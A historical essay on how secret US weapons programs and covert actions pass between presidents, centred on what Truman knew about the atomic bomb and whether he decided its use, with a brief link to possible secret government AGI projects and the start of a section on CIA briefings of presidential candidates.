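# Secret US strategic weapons programs across presidential transitions, 1945 to 2026

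## What is a secret weapons program, and what changes hands when a president leaves office?

A secret weapons program is a government effort to develop, build or plan the use of a weapon, under rules that limit knowledge of it to people officials have approved. How much stays hidden varies. Throughout the Cold War, the public knew that the United States had nuclear missiles but not what their targets were. The government kept even the existence of some other programs secret for years, including the first stealth aircraft.

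The United States has run such programs continuously since the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Between April 1945 and January 2025 the presidency changed hands fifteen times, and every new president took over secret work that a predecessor had begun. Some already knew a great deal about it, but Harry Truman learned the substance of the Manhattan Project only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

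### How the government keeps a weapon secret

Most American secrecy rests on presidential orders. Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, in December 2009, and the Pentagon still built on it when it rewrote its secrecy rules in September 2024. Officials classify a document by the harm they would expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US plan for general nuclear war from 1960 until 2003, was Top Secret. To read such a document, a person must hold a clearance at the right level, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need the information for the job, a condition that officials call need to know.

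A compartmented program enforces need to know with an access list, and only the people named on it may see the program's secrets, whatever their clearance. In August 1960, Dwight Eisenhower approved a compartment with the codeword TALENT-KEYHOLE for photographs from the first US reconnaissance satellites. A general with a Top Secret clearance who was not on the TALENT-KEYHOLE list had no right to see the pictures.

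Secret weapons programs are usually special access programs, a formal category with tighter access rules than a program's classification level requires. Under Obama's order, unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the secretaries of Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security. They may do so only if a statute requires it, or if the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. The Pentagon acknowledges some of its special access programs and keeps even the existence of others secret. One of the hidden programs was the F-117 stealth attack aircraft. Lockheed won the contract to develop it in late 1978, under Jimmy Carter. It first flew in June 1981, under Ronald Reagan, and the Pentagon acknowledged it only in November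 1988. The program therefore passed from one president to the next without the public knowing it existed.

Congress wrote separate secrecy rules for nuclear weapons into law. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, drawing on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines Restricted Data as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is classified automatically, without anyone having to stamp it. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the idea to the Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified". Officials there gave little thought to the principles of classification until around the end of the war, when they began to consider releasing some of the information.

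A magazine article tested the idea in 1979. *The Progressive*, a monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, and the government replied that the article still revealed Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), temporarily barred the magazine from publishing any Restricted Data in the article, and on 26 March he turned the ban into a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after other publications printed the secret. A new president can rewrite Obama's order with a signature, but Restricted Data is a category set by statute, and information leaves it only through the procedure in the Act.

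Covert action is a secret operation abroad in which the US government intends to hide its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first determine, in a written finding, that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the finding may be written up to 48 hours after the decision. Congress first required presidential findings in 1974 and enacted the core of the present text in 1991. The same rule covers cyber weapons when the government uses them this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Carter signed a finding in July 1979 for aid to rebels in Afghanistan, an operation that Reagan inherited and greatly enlarged. The statute sets no expiry date for findings,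 so an operation continues into the next presidency unless the new president stops it.

### Who puts a name on the list

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires someone who already has access to a program to nominate each new candidate and vouch for their need to know. An official called the access approval authority then agrees or refuses. The candidate must hold a current clearance, sign a further nondisclosure agreement and accept that they may have to take a polygraph. Program managers and the military services decide for their own people. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense or the director of the Special Access Program Central Office, which runs the system day to day, can approve access for anyone in the White House, Congress or the courts.

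This arrangement is awkward when administrations change, because the people best placed to admit the new team on the afternoon of an inauguration are likely to be career officials who worked for the old one. Deputy secretaries normally leave with the president who appointed them. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the director of the Central Office is a general, an admiral or a senior civil servant, and keeps the single master record of who has access to what. Some posts, however, carry access to every Pentagon special access program, under a scheme that the Deputy Secretary approves each year. The 2009 White House order also entitles the president's national security adviser to a briefing, on request, on any or all of an agency's special access programs. The adviser has to know to ask, but can ask about all of an agency's programs without having heard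 of a particular one.

The sitting president needs no nomination. Obama issued his order on the authority that the Constitution and the laws give a president, and the lists serve whoever holds that office. Cabinet officers have access to their own departments' programs, but a Secretary of State does not automatically have access to the Pentagon's. Program managers rank below them and usually know one program far better than any president will.

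Congress learns less about these programs, and through fewer people. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and waited thirty days. It must still give this notice, although its duty to send annual reports on the programs ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the Code. If the Secretary of Defense judges that a detail in a required report would harm national security, it goes only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. For the most closely held programs, which the Pentagon calls waived, the department normally limits congressional access to those two members, the committee's staff directors and one security manager. A parallel section of the Code governs the Energy Department agency that builds nuclear warheads, whose administrator may waive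 even the thirty-day wait.

The president can limit notification of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Every 180 days, the president must either open the finding to the full committees or give the eight a written reason for continuing to withhold it. A president who significantly changes an operation, including one a predecessor approved, must notify Congress again in writing.

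### The president-elect, until noon

The winner of a presidential election is not on any of these lists. Obama's order lets agencies waive the need-to-know rule for former presidents, but its access rules have no category for presidents-elect. Until the inauguration, a president-elect has no legal power over any program, cannot order a briefing, and learns only what the sitting president allows. The transition statutes now call for the winner to receive a classified summary of threats and major operations, but the outgoing administration writes it.

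Under the Twentieth Amendment, the old president's term ends and the new president's begins at noon on 20 January. At that moment the new president takes over from the old one the power to demand any information, and to continue, change, cancel or reveal a program within the limits set by statutes and congressional budgets.

### Knowledge, authority and momentum

A new president gains full authority over a secret program at a known time, and nobody can hold part of it back. Knowledge of the program comes in pieces, as one person briefs another, and may start to arrive months before the inauguration or well after it. The people who already know about the program must remember to mention it, explain it well, and be present to answer follow-up questions.

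*Momentum* is the people, contracts, plans and finished hardware a program already has. These stay in place when the president changes, so nobody has to hand them over. When Reagan took office, Lockheed had been working on the F-117 for about two years and was five months from a first flight. Nobody had to persuade him to start a stealth program, and ending it would have meant abandoning aircraft that were nearly ready.

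Military planning for a secret weapon can also begin years before it is ready. Under Department of Defense rules, officials are to tell the regional and other combatant commands about a secret capability once they expect it to have an operational effect within 36 months. If a weapon is due in January 2030, military planners can start learning about it in January 2027, almost two years before voters choose the president who would decide whether to use it.

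Closing a program also takes a lot of work. Officials have to write a plan that covers contracts, money, property, classified material, security, and effects on other programs and foreign partners. Even then, they may archive the program, which keeps its secrets under the same protection and limits access to a few security offices. The next president can therefore take office with nobody on staff who knows about a program that the last one closed. Lock-in is the extreme form of momentum, in which a successor can still reverse a decision but few would accept the consequences.

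How the three reach a new president depends on why the previous one left. Two of the fifteen handovers since 1945 followed a death, Roosevelt's in 1945 and John F. Kennedy's in 1963. In both cases the vice president took the oath within hours and could not consult his predecessor, but the cabinet, generals and program managers were still in their jobs. One handover followed a resignation, which Richard Nixon announced on the evening of 8 August 1974 and which took effect at noon the next day. Gerald Ford had a living predecessor and a staff in place, but almost no time to prepare.

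The other twelve followed elections. The transition between the vote and the inauguration lasts roughly eleven weeks, which is enough time for serious briefings if the sitting president wants them. But nearly all senior political appointees leave at the end of it, taking with them much of what they know about why programs developed as they did. In eleven of the twelve cases, the new president also came from the other party (George H. W. Bush in 1989 is the exception). The person deciding how much to disclose had therefore often just lost to the person asking, or had watched a chosen successor lose.

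### Why this history interests people who expect AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. It could write software, run scientific research or plan a military campaign about as well as today's specialists. Its builders would have to guard the model weights above all. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a file that can be copied like any other.

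Some people expect the US government to build AGI in secret, or to take control of a company's attempt. They look to weapons programs because these are the closest precedent for a long, costly and highly technical secret project that one president starts and another has to finish. Presidential elections are held on a fixed schedule, however close such a project is to success, so a new president could take office in the month it begins to work.

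Some official work on AI is already classified, although it does not amount to a weapons program. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that creates a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced AI models, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic eavesdropping, decides which models count as "covered". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Unless Trump or Congress ends the process first, the president who takes office on 20 January 2029 will inherit it, along with the accumulated test results and the list of people allowed to read them.

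## What did Truman know about the atomic bomb when he took office, and what could he still change?

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Harry Truman, who had been vice president for less than three months, took the oath that evening. The Manhattan Project was nearly three years old. Its managers expected a usable bomb in about sixteen weeks, and the Army Air Forces had already trained a special unit to drop it.

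Accounts conflict on what Truman already knew. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he was unaware of the project before Roosevelt's death, and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders* says he learned of it the day after. Some histories of the war say he had already picked up hints. Documents from 1943 support this, and one of them is more specific than a hint.

### The senator and the plant at Pasco

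In March 1941 the Senate formed a special committee, led by Truman, to investigate the national defense program. Its search for waste and corruption in military contracts made him nationally known. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Truman noticed that millions of dollars were going to something labelled only "Expediting Production". The Manhattan Project's managers had chosen that title because it revealed nothing.

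In June 1943 Truman's Senate committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, in Washington State, where the Army was about to build the Hanford plutonium plant. To stop the questions, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephone Truman on 17 June. In the transcript reposted in *Truman* (2005), Stimson calls the plant part of "a very important secret development" and counts himself among the "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it. He was exaggerating, since Roosevelt's policy group for the project alone had five members. Truman answered "Well, all right then", and before the call ended told Stimson he did not need to hear anything else. He agreed to leave the site alone on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it.

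The Energy Department's historians write that Truman did not realize at the time that he had come across the Manhattan Project. That may be strictly true, because he did not know the name. But on 15 July 1943, four weeks after the call, he wrote about the land deal to Lewis Schwellenbach, a federal judge in Washington State who had served with him in the Senate and had no part in the project. Truman wrote that someone, whom he did not name, had told him the Army was building a plant there to make a terrific explosion for a secret weapon. He hoped it would work.

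By the summer of 1943 Truman knew that the government was developing a secret explosive weapon, roughly where one of the plants was, and that Stimson personally vouched for it. Nothing in the letter suggests that he knew the explosive was atomic or what one bomb could do to a city.

Truman seems to have learned little more through official channels. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), prepared for Truman's first full briefing, lists the members of Congress whom Roosevelt had allowed the War Department to inform so that the project could get its money. Truman was not among the four senators and three House leaders listed. His predecessor as vice president, Henry Wallace, had sat on Roosevelt's atomic policy group, but Roosevelt did not give Truman the same access when he took over the office. Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, knew more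 about the bomb than Truman did in the first days of Truman's presidency.

### Thirteen days

In his memoirs, Truman recalled that Stimson stayed behind after a short cabinet meeting on the evening of 12 April. Stimson told him about an immense project to develop a new explosive of almost unbelievable power, but said nothing more. The next day Truman learned more from James Byrnes, a former senator who had run the war economy for Roosevelt and would soon become Truman's Secretary of State. The Park Service's date matches that second conversation.

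Byrnes and Stimson told Truman different things about the bomb. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Byrnes was enthusiastic about a weapon that would let the United States dictate terms at the end of the war. Stimson thought more about how the bomb would upset the international order and what governments would have to change to keep the peace. Truman therefore heard about the bomb's diplomatic advantages from a political ally twelve days before he saw a proper report on it.

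The letter that led to the full briefing is dated 24 April. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, Stimson (1945) reminded the president that he had mentioned "a highly secret matter" shortly after Truman took office, and had not pressed it because of the strain Truman was under. This supports Truman's memory that Stimson spoke to him early on, though it does not establish the day. Stimson now wanted to talk "without much further delay" because, he wrote, the matter had a bearing on current foreign relations. He did not tell Truman that anyone was waiting for a decision about using the bomb.

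Time's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* says that neither Stimson nor Groves was in a hurry to brief Truman because both knew that the important choices had already been made. They may also have waited out of consideration for an overwhelmed president. The timing fits the article's explanation at least as well, since the bomb's schedule did not slip while Truman remained uninformed.

Truman could not have caught up on the project from the White House files. Roosevelt had received his reports by hand, through Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, and Groves took every one back to keep "a single repository". One important paper stayed with Roosevelt's staff, who misfiled it. It was a note that Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had initialled in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York. It said that the bomb might "after mature consideration" be used against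 Japan, which should be warned that the attacks would continue until it surrendered. War Department officials learned of the note from the British in 1945. Truman remembered arriving unprepared, and in 1952 he offered briefings to both candidates for his job.

### Forty-five minutes on 25 April

Groves entered the White House through a back door on 25 April to avoid reporters. He and Stimson each brought a paper. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), estimates that the meeting lasted 45 minutes or less, and doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new and surprising material in that time.

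Stimson opened his three-page paper by predicting that within four months the United States would probably have completed "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", a passage Hamby quotes in *Truman and the Bomb*. He expected the American monopoly to end and warned that unchecked spread of the weapon might completely destroy modern civilization. He argued that the United States, having made the bomb, bore a moral responsibility for any disaster it led to. He thought that if governments could agree on proper controls, they might also secure a lasting peace.

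Groves's 23-page paper resembled a company report and described two kinds of bomb. In the gun type, a short cannon inside the casing fires one piece of uranium into another, and together they make enough material to explode. In the implosion type, a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a small ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Groves expected to have the first gun-type bomb around 1 August, without a full-scale test beforehand. He expected the second before the end of the year and later ones about every sixty days. Implosion had given the scientists more trouble. He hoped to test it in early July and to have one such bomb every ten days from late August.

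The yields Groves first gave Truman were estimates, and the one for the implosion bomb was several times too low. He put the gun-type bomb at the equivalent of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and the implosion bomb at only 4,000 to 6,000. After the first implosion test, in July, he put the energy released at more than 15,000 to 20,000 tons.

Much of the report described the size of the program Roosevelt had built. Oak Ridge, the new town in Tennessee that served the uranium plants, had about 78,000 people in and around it. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, employed about 6,100. The government was buying up uranium ore in the Belgian Congo through a trust it shared with Britain. Truman also learned that under the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had signed in August 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against a third country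 without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in early July 1945.

Groves wrote only briefly about the use of the bomb. "The target is and was always expected to be Japan," he wrote, and the first members of the bomber group were about to leave for their overseas base. He named no city and gave no estimate of deaths in his plan of operations.

Accounts of Truman's reaction differ. The Department of Energy's *The War Enters Its Final Phase* describes a president who asked many questions and clearly understood what the bomb would mean for coming diplomacy and military plans. Groves remembered, more than a decade later, that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson replied that the project was too big for a shorter paper. Groves was relieved that Truman, who had investigated waste in defense contracts as a senator, showed no concern about the money.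 Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman remembered how the War Department had kept his committee out, and that he now understood why.

Truman does not ask in any of these accounts whether to use the bomb, which places it might hit or how many people it would kill, and nobody invited him to. Stimson's paper covered the years after the war and Groves's covered production, and neither ended with a choice for him to make about Japan. To reopen the question of using the bomb, he would have had to think of it himself, in a meeting where everything else was also new to him.

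### What officials had not yet settled

On 25 April the plan specified the enemy country, the aircraft and an approximate date, but no cities. Two days later the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, began choosing the cities. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the committee's records. At the first meeting, members noted that Hiroshima was the largest untouched target not on the bomber command's priority list. On 10 and 11 May they looked for "a large urban area of more than three miles diameter" and discussed the psychological effect of the attack. They wanted a city that earlier raids had not damaged, so that the bomb's effects would be easy to see.

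Truman had no part in this, but he did approve a second body, to advise on the use of the bomb in the war and on atomic policy after it. Stimson proposed it a week after the briefing and became its chairman. He called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to want a permanent commission later. Byrnes sat on it as the president's representative.

The committee's main discussion of the target was on 31 May. The members wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan and agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the houses would hold women and children. A few days later, the committee's secretary recorded that the attack should come without warning. On 21 June the committee again recommended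 to Stimson a "dual target" of a military installation or war plant among homes and other easily damaged buildings, as quoted in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*.

Some of the people involved had doubts, but these did not change the recommendation. Two days before the May meeting, Marshall warned Stimson and his assistant secretary of the "opprobrium" that an ill-considered use of the bomb might bring. Ralph Bard, the Navy Department's representative on the Interim Committee, had second thoughts after the committee reported.

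Byrnes brought Truman the committee's view. Truman accepted it on 1 June, according to the Park Service and the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The Foundation adds that he could see no alternative. Whether Byrnes repeated the part about workers' houses matters a great deal to the later argument about what Truman understood.

On 6 June Truman and Stimson discussed the wider bombing of Japan. Stimson wrote in his note of the conversation that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. He also feared that the Air Force might leave so little of Japan standing that the new weapon would have no fair background against which to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

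Truman had much more influence over diplomacy than over targets. Stimson wrote in his diary in May that the bomb would be the "master card" in dealing with the Soviet Union. On 21 May Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay meeting Stalin and Churchill until July, after the first test. The historian Gar Alperovitz treats this as evidence that Truman meant to use the bomb to pressure the Soviets. Others, including Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, deny that intimidating Moscow had anything to do with the date of the conference. On either reading, Truman fitted his timetable to the one Groves had set.

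Truman could also have changed the surrender terms for Japan. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, urged the government to tell the Japanese publicly that unconditional surrender would not mean the destruction of their nation. Stimson saw softer terms and the atomic bomb as two possible ways to avoid an invasion. Truman had inherited Roosevelt's insistence on unconditional surrender along with the bomb, but the public knew far more about the surrender policy. Revising it would have hurt him politically in a way that letting Groves proceed did not.

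It is unclear whether any president approved the Trinity test. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, searched the records assuming that Roosevelt or Truman must have approved it, but found that the memoirs and earlier histories did not address the question. He suggested that the decision may have come gradually as the scientists produced new data. The device was detonated in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, while Truman was at Potsdam, outside Berlin, for the conference with Stalin and Churchill.

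The first news of the bomb test came in a cable from George Harrison, Stimson's assistant for atomic matters. Worded as medical news, it read "operated on this morning" and said the results already exceeded expectations (*Department of the Army Files*). Stimson took it to Truman and Byrnes at once. Five days later he brought them Groves's full account, *The Test* (1945), in which Groves wrote that he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter from such a bomb. Truman said the report gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence". According to Stimson's record, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, Churchill had noticed at that day's session that Truman "stood up to the Russians", but did not understand why until he read the report himself.

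Truman also had to decide what to tell Stalin. On 24 July, as casually as he could and without his own interpreter, he mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

### Kyoto and the strike order

Truman took a direct part in choosing the targets only once, over Kyoto. The Army's planners wanted the old imperial capital at the top of the list, and Groves said in an interview around 1963 that it "would have been the first city bombed". Stimson had removed it but expected the planners to keep trying to restore it, so he took the matter to Truman at Potsdam.

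Truman and Stimson each recorded their conversation of 24 July, and the differences between the two accounts are the best evidence of Truman's state of mind. Stimson's diary gives a strategic reason for sparing Kyoto. He wrote that he had warned Truman that bombing it would cause bitterness that might make it impossible to reconcile the Japanese to the United States rather than to the Russians, and that Truman had agreed "with the utmost emphasis". Truman (1945), in the journal he kept at the conference, wrote the next day that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. He wrote that they could not drop it on the old capital or the new one, and that he and Stimson were "in accord". He added, "The target will be a purely military one."

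The same entry shows that Truman had absorbed much of Groves's report on the test. He correctly recorded the crater's width and depth, and that the blast had knocked down a second steel tower half a mile away. He also made small mistakes, such as giving the height of the bomb's own tower as 60 feet instead of 100. He added that the Allies would warn Japan and give it a chance to surrender, although he was sure it would refuse. The Potsdam Declaration, issued on 26 July, threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb.

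On the day Truman wrote those lines, the War Department sent the order to bomb to General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Groves had drafted it, and General Thomas Handy, acting as Army chief of staff while Marshall was in Germany, signed it. The War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) told him to deliver the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. It listed four possible targets: Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. Spaatz was to drop more bombs on the same cities as soon as the project staff had them ready. The order did not tell him to select a military objective within any of the cities or to spare civilians.

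Handy wrote that he was issuing this order with the approval of the Secretary of War and the chief of staff, and it mentions the president only in a paragraph on who could release information to the public. The Energy Department's history nevertheless describes the order as approved by Truman. So does the commentary in *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945), which adds that the cities themselves were the targets. Truman was in the same town as Stimson and Marshall, and his journal shows that he knew an attack was coming, so he very likely knew of the order, though that is much less than signing it. Groves told his interviewers that later writers had imagined a formal paper in which the president named a place and a date, and that this was "not the way it was done."

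People sometimes mistake Truman's handwritten approval of a press release about the bomb for the missing order to use it. On 30 July Stimson, by then back in Washington, cabled that the work was moving so fast that the president must approve a public statement about the bomb. Officials had been drafting the statement for weeks, according to Prologue Magazine, the journal of the National Archives. Truman replied on the back of the message that Stimson could release it when ready, but not before 2 August.

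Truman may also have misunderstood how many bombs were coming. The cable that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave a date of about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the second. These dates covered only the implosion design and left out the untested gun-type bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first implosion bomb. Wellerstein finds it unclear whether Truman knew that two bombs would fall in quick succession, followed by a pause. The mistake is easy to make, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation makes it by giving 6 and 24 August as the dates for the first and second bombs. Groves had described both production lines in April, but only in one passage of a 23-page document.

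The Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. It needed no second order for Nagasaki because the first already covered "additional bombs". If Truman had wanted to weigh the effect of Hiroshima before another city was bombed, he would have had to know that a second attack was coming and intervene within those three days.

### The halt of 10 August

Truman did step in on 10 August, four days after Hiroshima. That day, after Japan had offered to surrender on a condition about the emperor, Groves told Marshall in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Groves, 1945) that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and that he expected it to be ready for use after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the foot of the page: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

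That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Wallace, who was there as Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". There is no written order from Truman to match Marshall's note, and historians do not know what time that day Marshall wrote it, but the note and Wallace's diary agree on the main point.

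Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but Wellerstein finds from papers of the time that he did all he could to have the next bomb ready quickly and belonged to a group of generals who wanted more pressure to use it. The 25 July order had left the timing of each further bomb to the project staff and the weather, but after 10 August each one needed the president's approval. Truman made that change about seventeen weeks into his presidency with no statute or committee behind it, and the Army complied.

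Truman had not ruled out using the bomb again. On 14 August 1945, British diplomats cabled London that he had told them sadly he now had no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo (National Security Archive, 2017). News of Japan's surrender reached him a few hours later. The president kept control of the bomb after the war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the laboratories and factories that made it under civilian management.

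### Did he decide?

Truman said that the decision to use the bomb was his. In December 1945 he drafted a speech for the Gridiron Club, an association of Washington journalists, in which he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make". He wrote that he had made it at Potsdam, after he and Stimson had weighed it "most prayerfully". In 1947 Stimson published a fuller account in *Harper's* magazine to answer critics of the bombings. He presented the use of the bomb as a considered choice, made to avoid a costly invasion. The National Security Archive judges that Truman assigned himself more responsibility than the record supports, because he had agreed well before Potsdam that the Army would use the bomb as soon as it was ready.

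Groves thought Truman had hardly decided anything. In his memoirs he described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", a decision not to upset the existing plans. Groves's biographer Robert Norris agrees, and Bernstein found that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would and should be used. According to an essay on Not Even Past, a history site run from the University of Texas, the archives hold very little evidence of an affirmative decision, but Truman certainly did not stop a process that already had enormous momentum.

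The April report, which already named Japan as the target, supports the argument that Truman was largely passive, as do the wording of the strike order and the lack of any presidential paper ordering an attack. One weakness is that the argument's best-known witness is Groves. Wellerstein calls his recollections "self-justifying to a fault" and advises heavy skepticism about them. Groves had regarded Stimson's rescue of Kyoto as interference, which gave him reasons to remember a passive president. The argument also fits the weeks up to 9 August far better than the day after.

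Historians who hold that Truman knew what he was approving point to the choices he had. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made "a real decision" when he chose between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. He could have clarified the surrender terms, or waited to see what a Soviet attack on Japan would do. The strongest evidence that he understood the target is the recommendation Byrnes brought him on 1 June and his talk with Stimson five days later. Truman laughed during that talk about the Air Force leaving too little of Japan to bomb, so he knew the new weapon was meant for something the Air Force might otherwise have burned down.

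Alex Wellerstein accepts that Truman knew the bomb was coming and was content to see it used, but argues that Truman did not know what it was about to hit. In *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (2026), an interview by the American Institute of Physics, he argues that most scholars have misread Truman's 25 July journal entry, which called the target "purely military". They take the phrase as self-deception or as a line written for posterity, but he thinks Truman believed it. Stimson had pressed Truman to spare Kyoto as a city of civilians and culture, and had contrasted it with Hiroshima as a place of military value. Truman, who had seen neither city, concluded that Hiroshima was something like a large base.

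Several later events fit this interpretation. On 8 August Stimson showed Truman the first photographs of the damage. In his radio address the next day, Truman called Hiroshima a military base and said that the Americans had chosen it to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. On 10 August he stopped the atomic bombing and talked about children. In the Gridiron draft he described the bomb as a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine those words coming from someone who felt good about what he had done.

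The theory explains the sudden halt better than its rivals do, but it depends on reading one private diary entry literally. Hiroshima did contain an important army headquarters, and in 1945 American officials often called a whole city a military target because it had a garrison or war plants. Truman could have used the phrase in that loose way. He could also have known about the houses and preferred not to mention them on a day when he was persuading himself that he had behaved well. The halt is also ambiguous. Truman might have understood the target in principle and still recoiled from photographs of it, and on 10 August Japan had just offered to surrender, which was a sufficient military reason to pause.

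Groves's and Wellerstein's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Groves describes who made the plan and Wellerstein describes what Truman thought was in it. Truman only had to let the plan go ahead, so he had little occasion to discover any misunderstanding of it. His signature wasn't required, so nobody had to brief him on Hiroshima's population to get it.

On the surviving evidence, Truman knew about the weapon, had accepted its use by 1 June, and set neither the date nor the list of cities. It is plausible that he misunderstood the target, but I can't make a stronger claim without knowing what Byrnes told him on 1 June. No minutes of that conversation exist, and the two men at the Kyoto meeting left conflicting records of the meeting's purpose.

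## How did briefing the next president become routine, and what do the briefings leave out?

Truman came to office uninformed in 1945, so before the 1952 election he offered briefings to both candidates, the Republican Dwight Eisenhower and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. "There were so many things I did not know when I became President," he told General Walter Bedell Smith in the summer of 1952. Smith was director of central intelligence, and Truman wanted the briefings to come from his officers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which did not exist when Roosevelt died. The offer became a custom, though candidates can refuse it, as Barry Goldwater did in 1964.

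Most of what the public knows about these sessions comes from John Helgerson's *Getting to Know the President* (2012), which draws on CIA files and interviews with four former presidents. Helgerson led the team that briefed Bill Clinton in Arkansas after the 1992 election. He found then that the agency had kept no systematic records of its earlier briefings, and he wrote the book partly to provide them. The CIA published it, and Helgerson deliberately left out most of what presidents said in private, so it is a better guide to the dates and subjects of the briefings than to what anyone thought of them.

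### The lunch Eisenhower refused

In August 1952 Truman invited each candidate to lunch with his cabinet, where Smith and other CIA officers would report on the foreign situation and the White House staff would cover other matters. He also offered weekly CIA reports. Stevenson accepted both. Eisenhower declined the lunch, saying he should receive only communications "that could be known to all the American people". He accepted the reports on the understanding that they would not limit what he could say about foreign policy.

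Eisenhower explained himself more frankly to Smith, his wartime chief of staff. He wrote that to "the political mind", Stevenson's lunch looked like an administration using all its resources to elect its own candidate. Truman sent Eisenhower a handwritten note telling him he had let "a bunch of screwballs" come between them. According to Helgerson's *Truman and Eisenhower*, the quarrel nearly ended the briefings before they began. They survived because Eisenhower saw the CIA as fairly apolitical.

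CIA officer Melvin Hendrickson briefed Eisenhower four times between 30 August and 25 October, twice aboard his campaign train. Eisenhower usually read for 15 or 20 minutes, then talked for slightly less time. The briefing package usually held twenty or more items of a paragraph or two, each on one country. The Soviet Union, Iran, Korea, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Japan came up almost every time, and the items covered more than fifty countries in all. Hendrickson added a longer article, most often on Iran, and the conclusions of one or two National Intelligence Estimates, which give the collective judgment of the US intelligence agencies. Stevenson got nearly the same package, but without the material from intercepted communications.

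At the end of the fourth session, Eisenhower thanked the CIA but said that he "missed the G-3 information". In an Army headquarters, the G-2 staff reports on the enemy and the G-3 staff handles the army's own operations. Eisenhower thought nobody could fully understand the situations under discussion without both kinds of information, and the CIA had given him only the first.

After Eisenhower won the election, Truman received him at the White House on 18 November and gave him a CIA digest of world intelligence, but he told Smith that he had kept the conversation "general on purpose, for political reasons". Eisenhower later wrote that the meeting "added little to my knowledge". Three days after it, Truman told an audience at the CIA that he wanted his successor to carry on "as if no election had ever taken place", and that he was giving him more information than any earlier president had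 on taking office. This last claim was probably true of foreign affairs, but Eisenhower learned about the newest American nuclear weapons separately, from the Atomic Energy Commission.

### What Kennedy heard about Cuba

During the 1952 campaign, the CIA did not have to decide whether to tell a candidate about a covert action as important as the 1953 removal of Iran's prime minister, because serious talks with Britain about that operation began only after the election. The agency did face such a decision in the summer of 1960. In March, Eisenhower had approved a secret program to undermine Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, and his vice president, Richard Nixon, was running against Senator John F. Kennedy.

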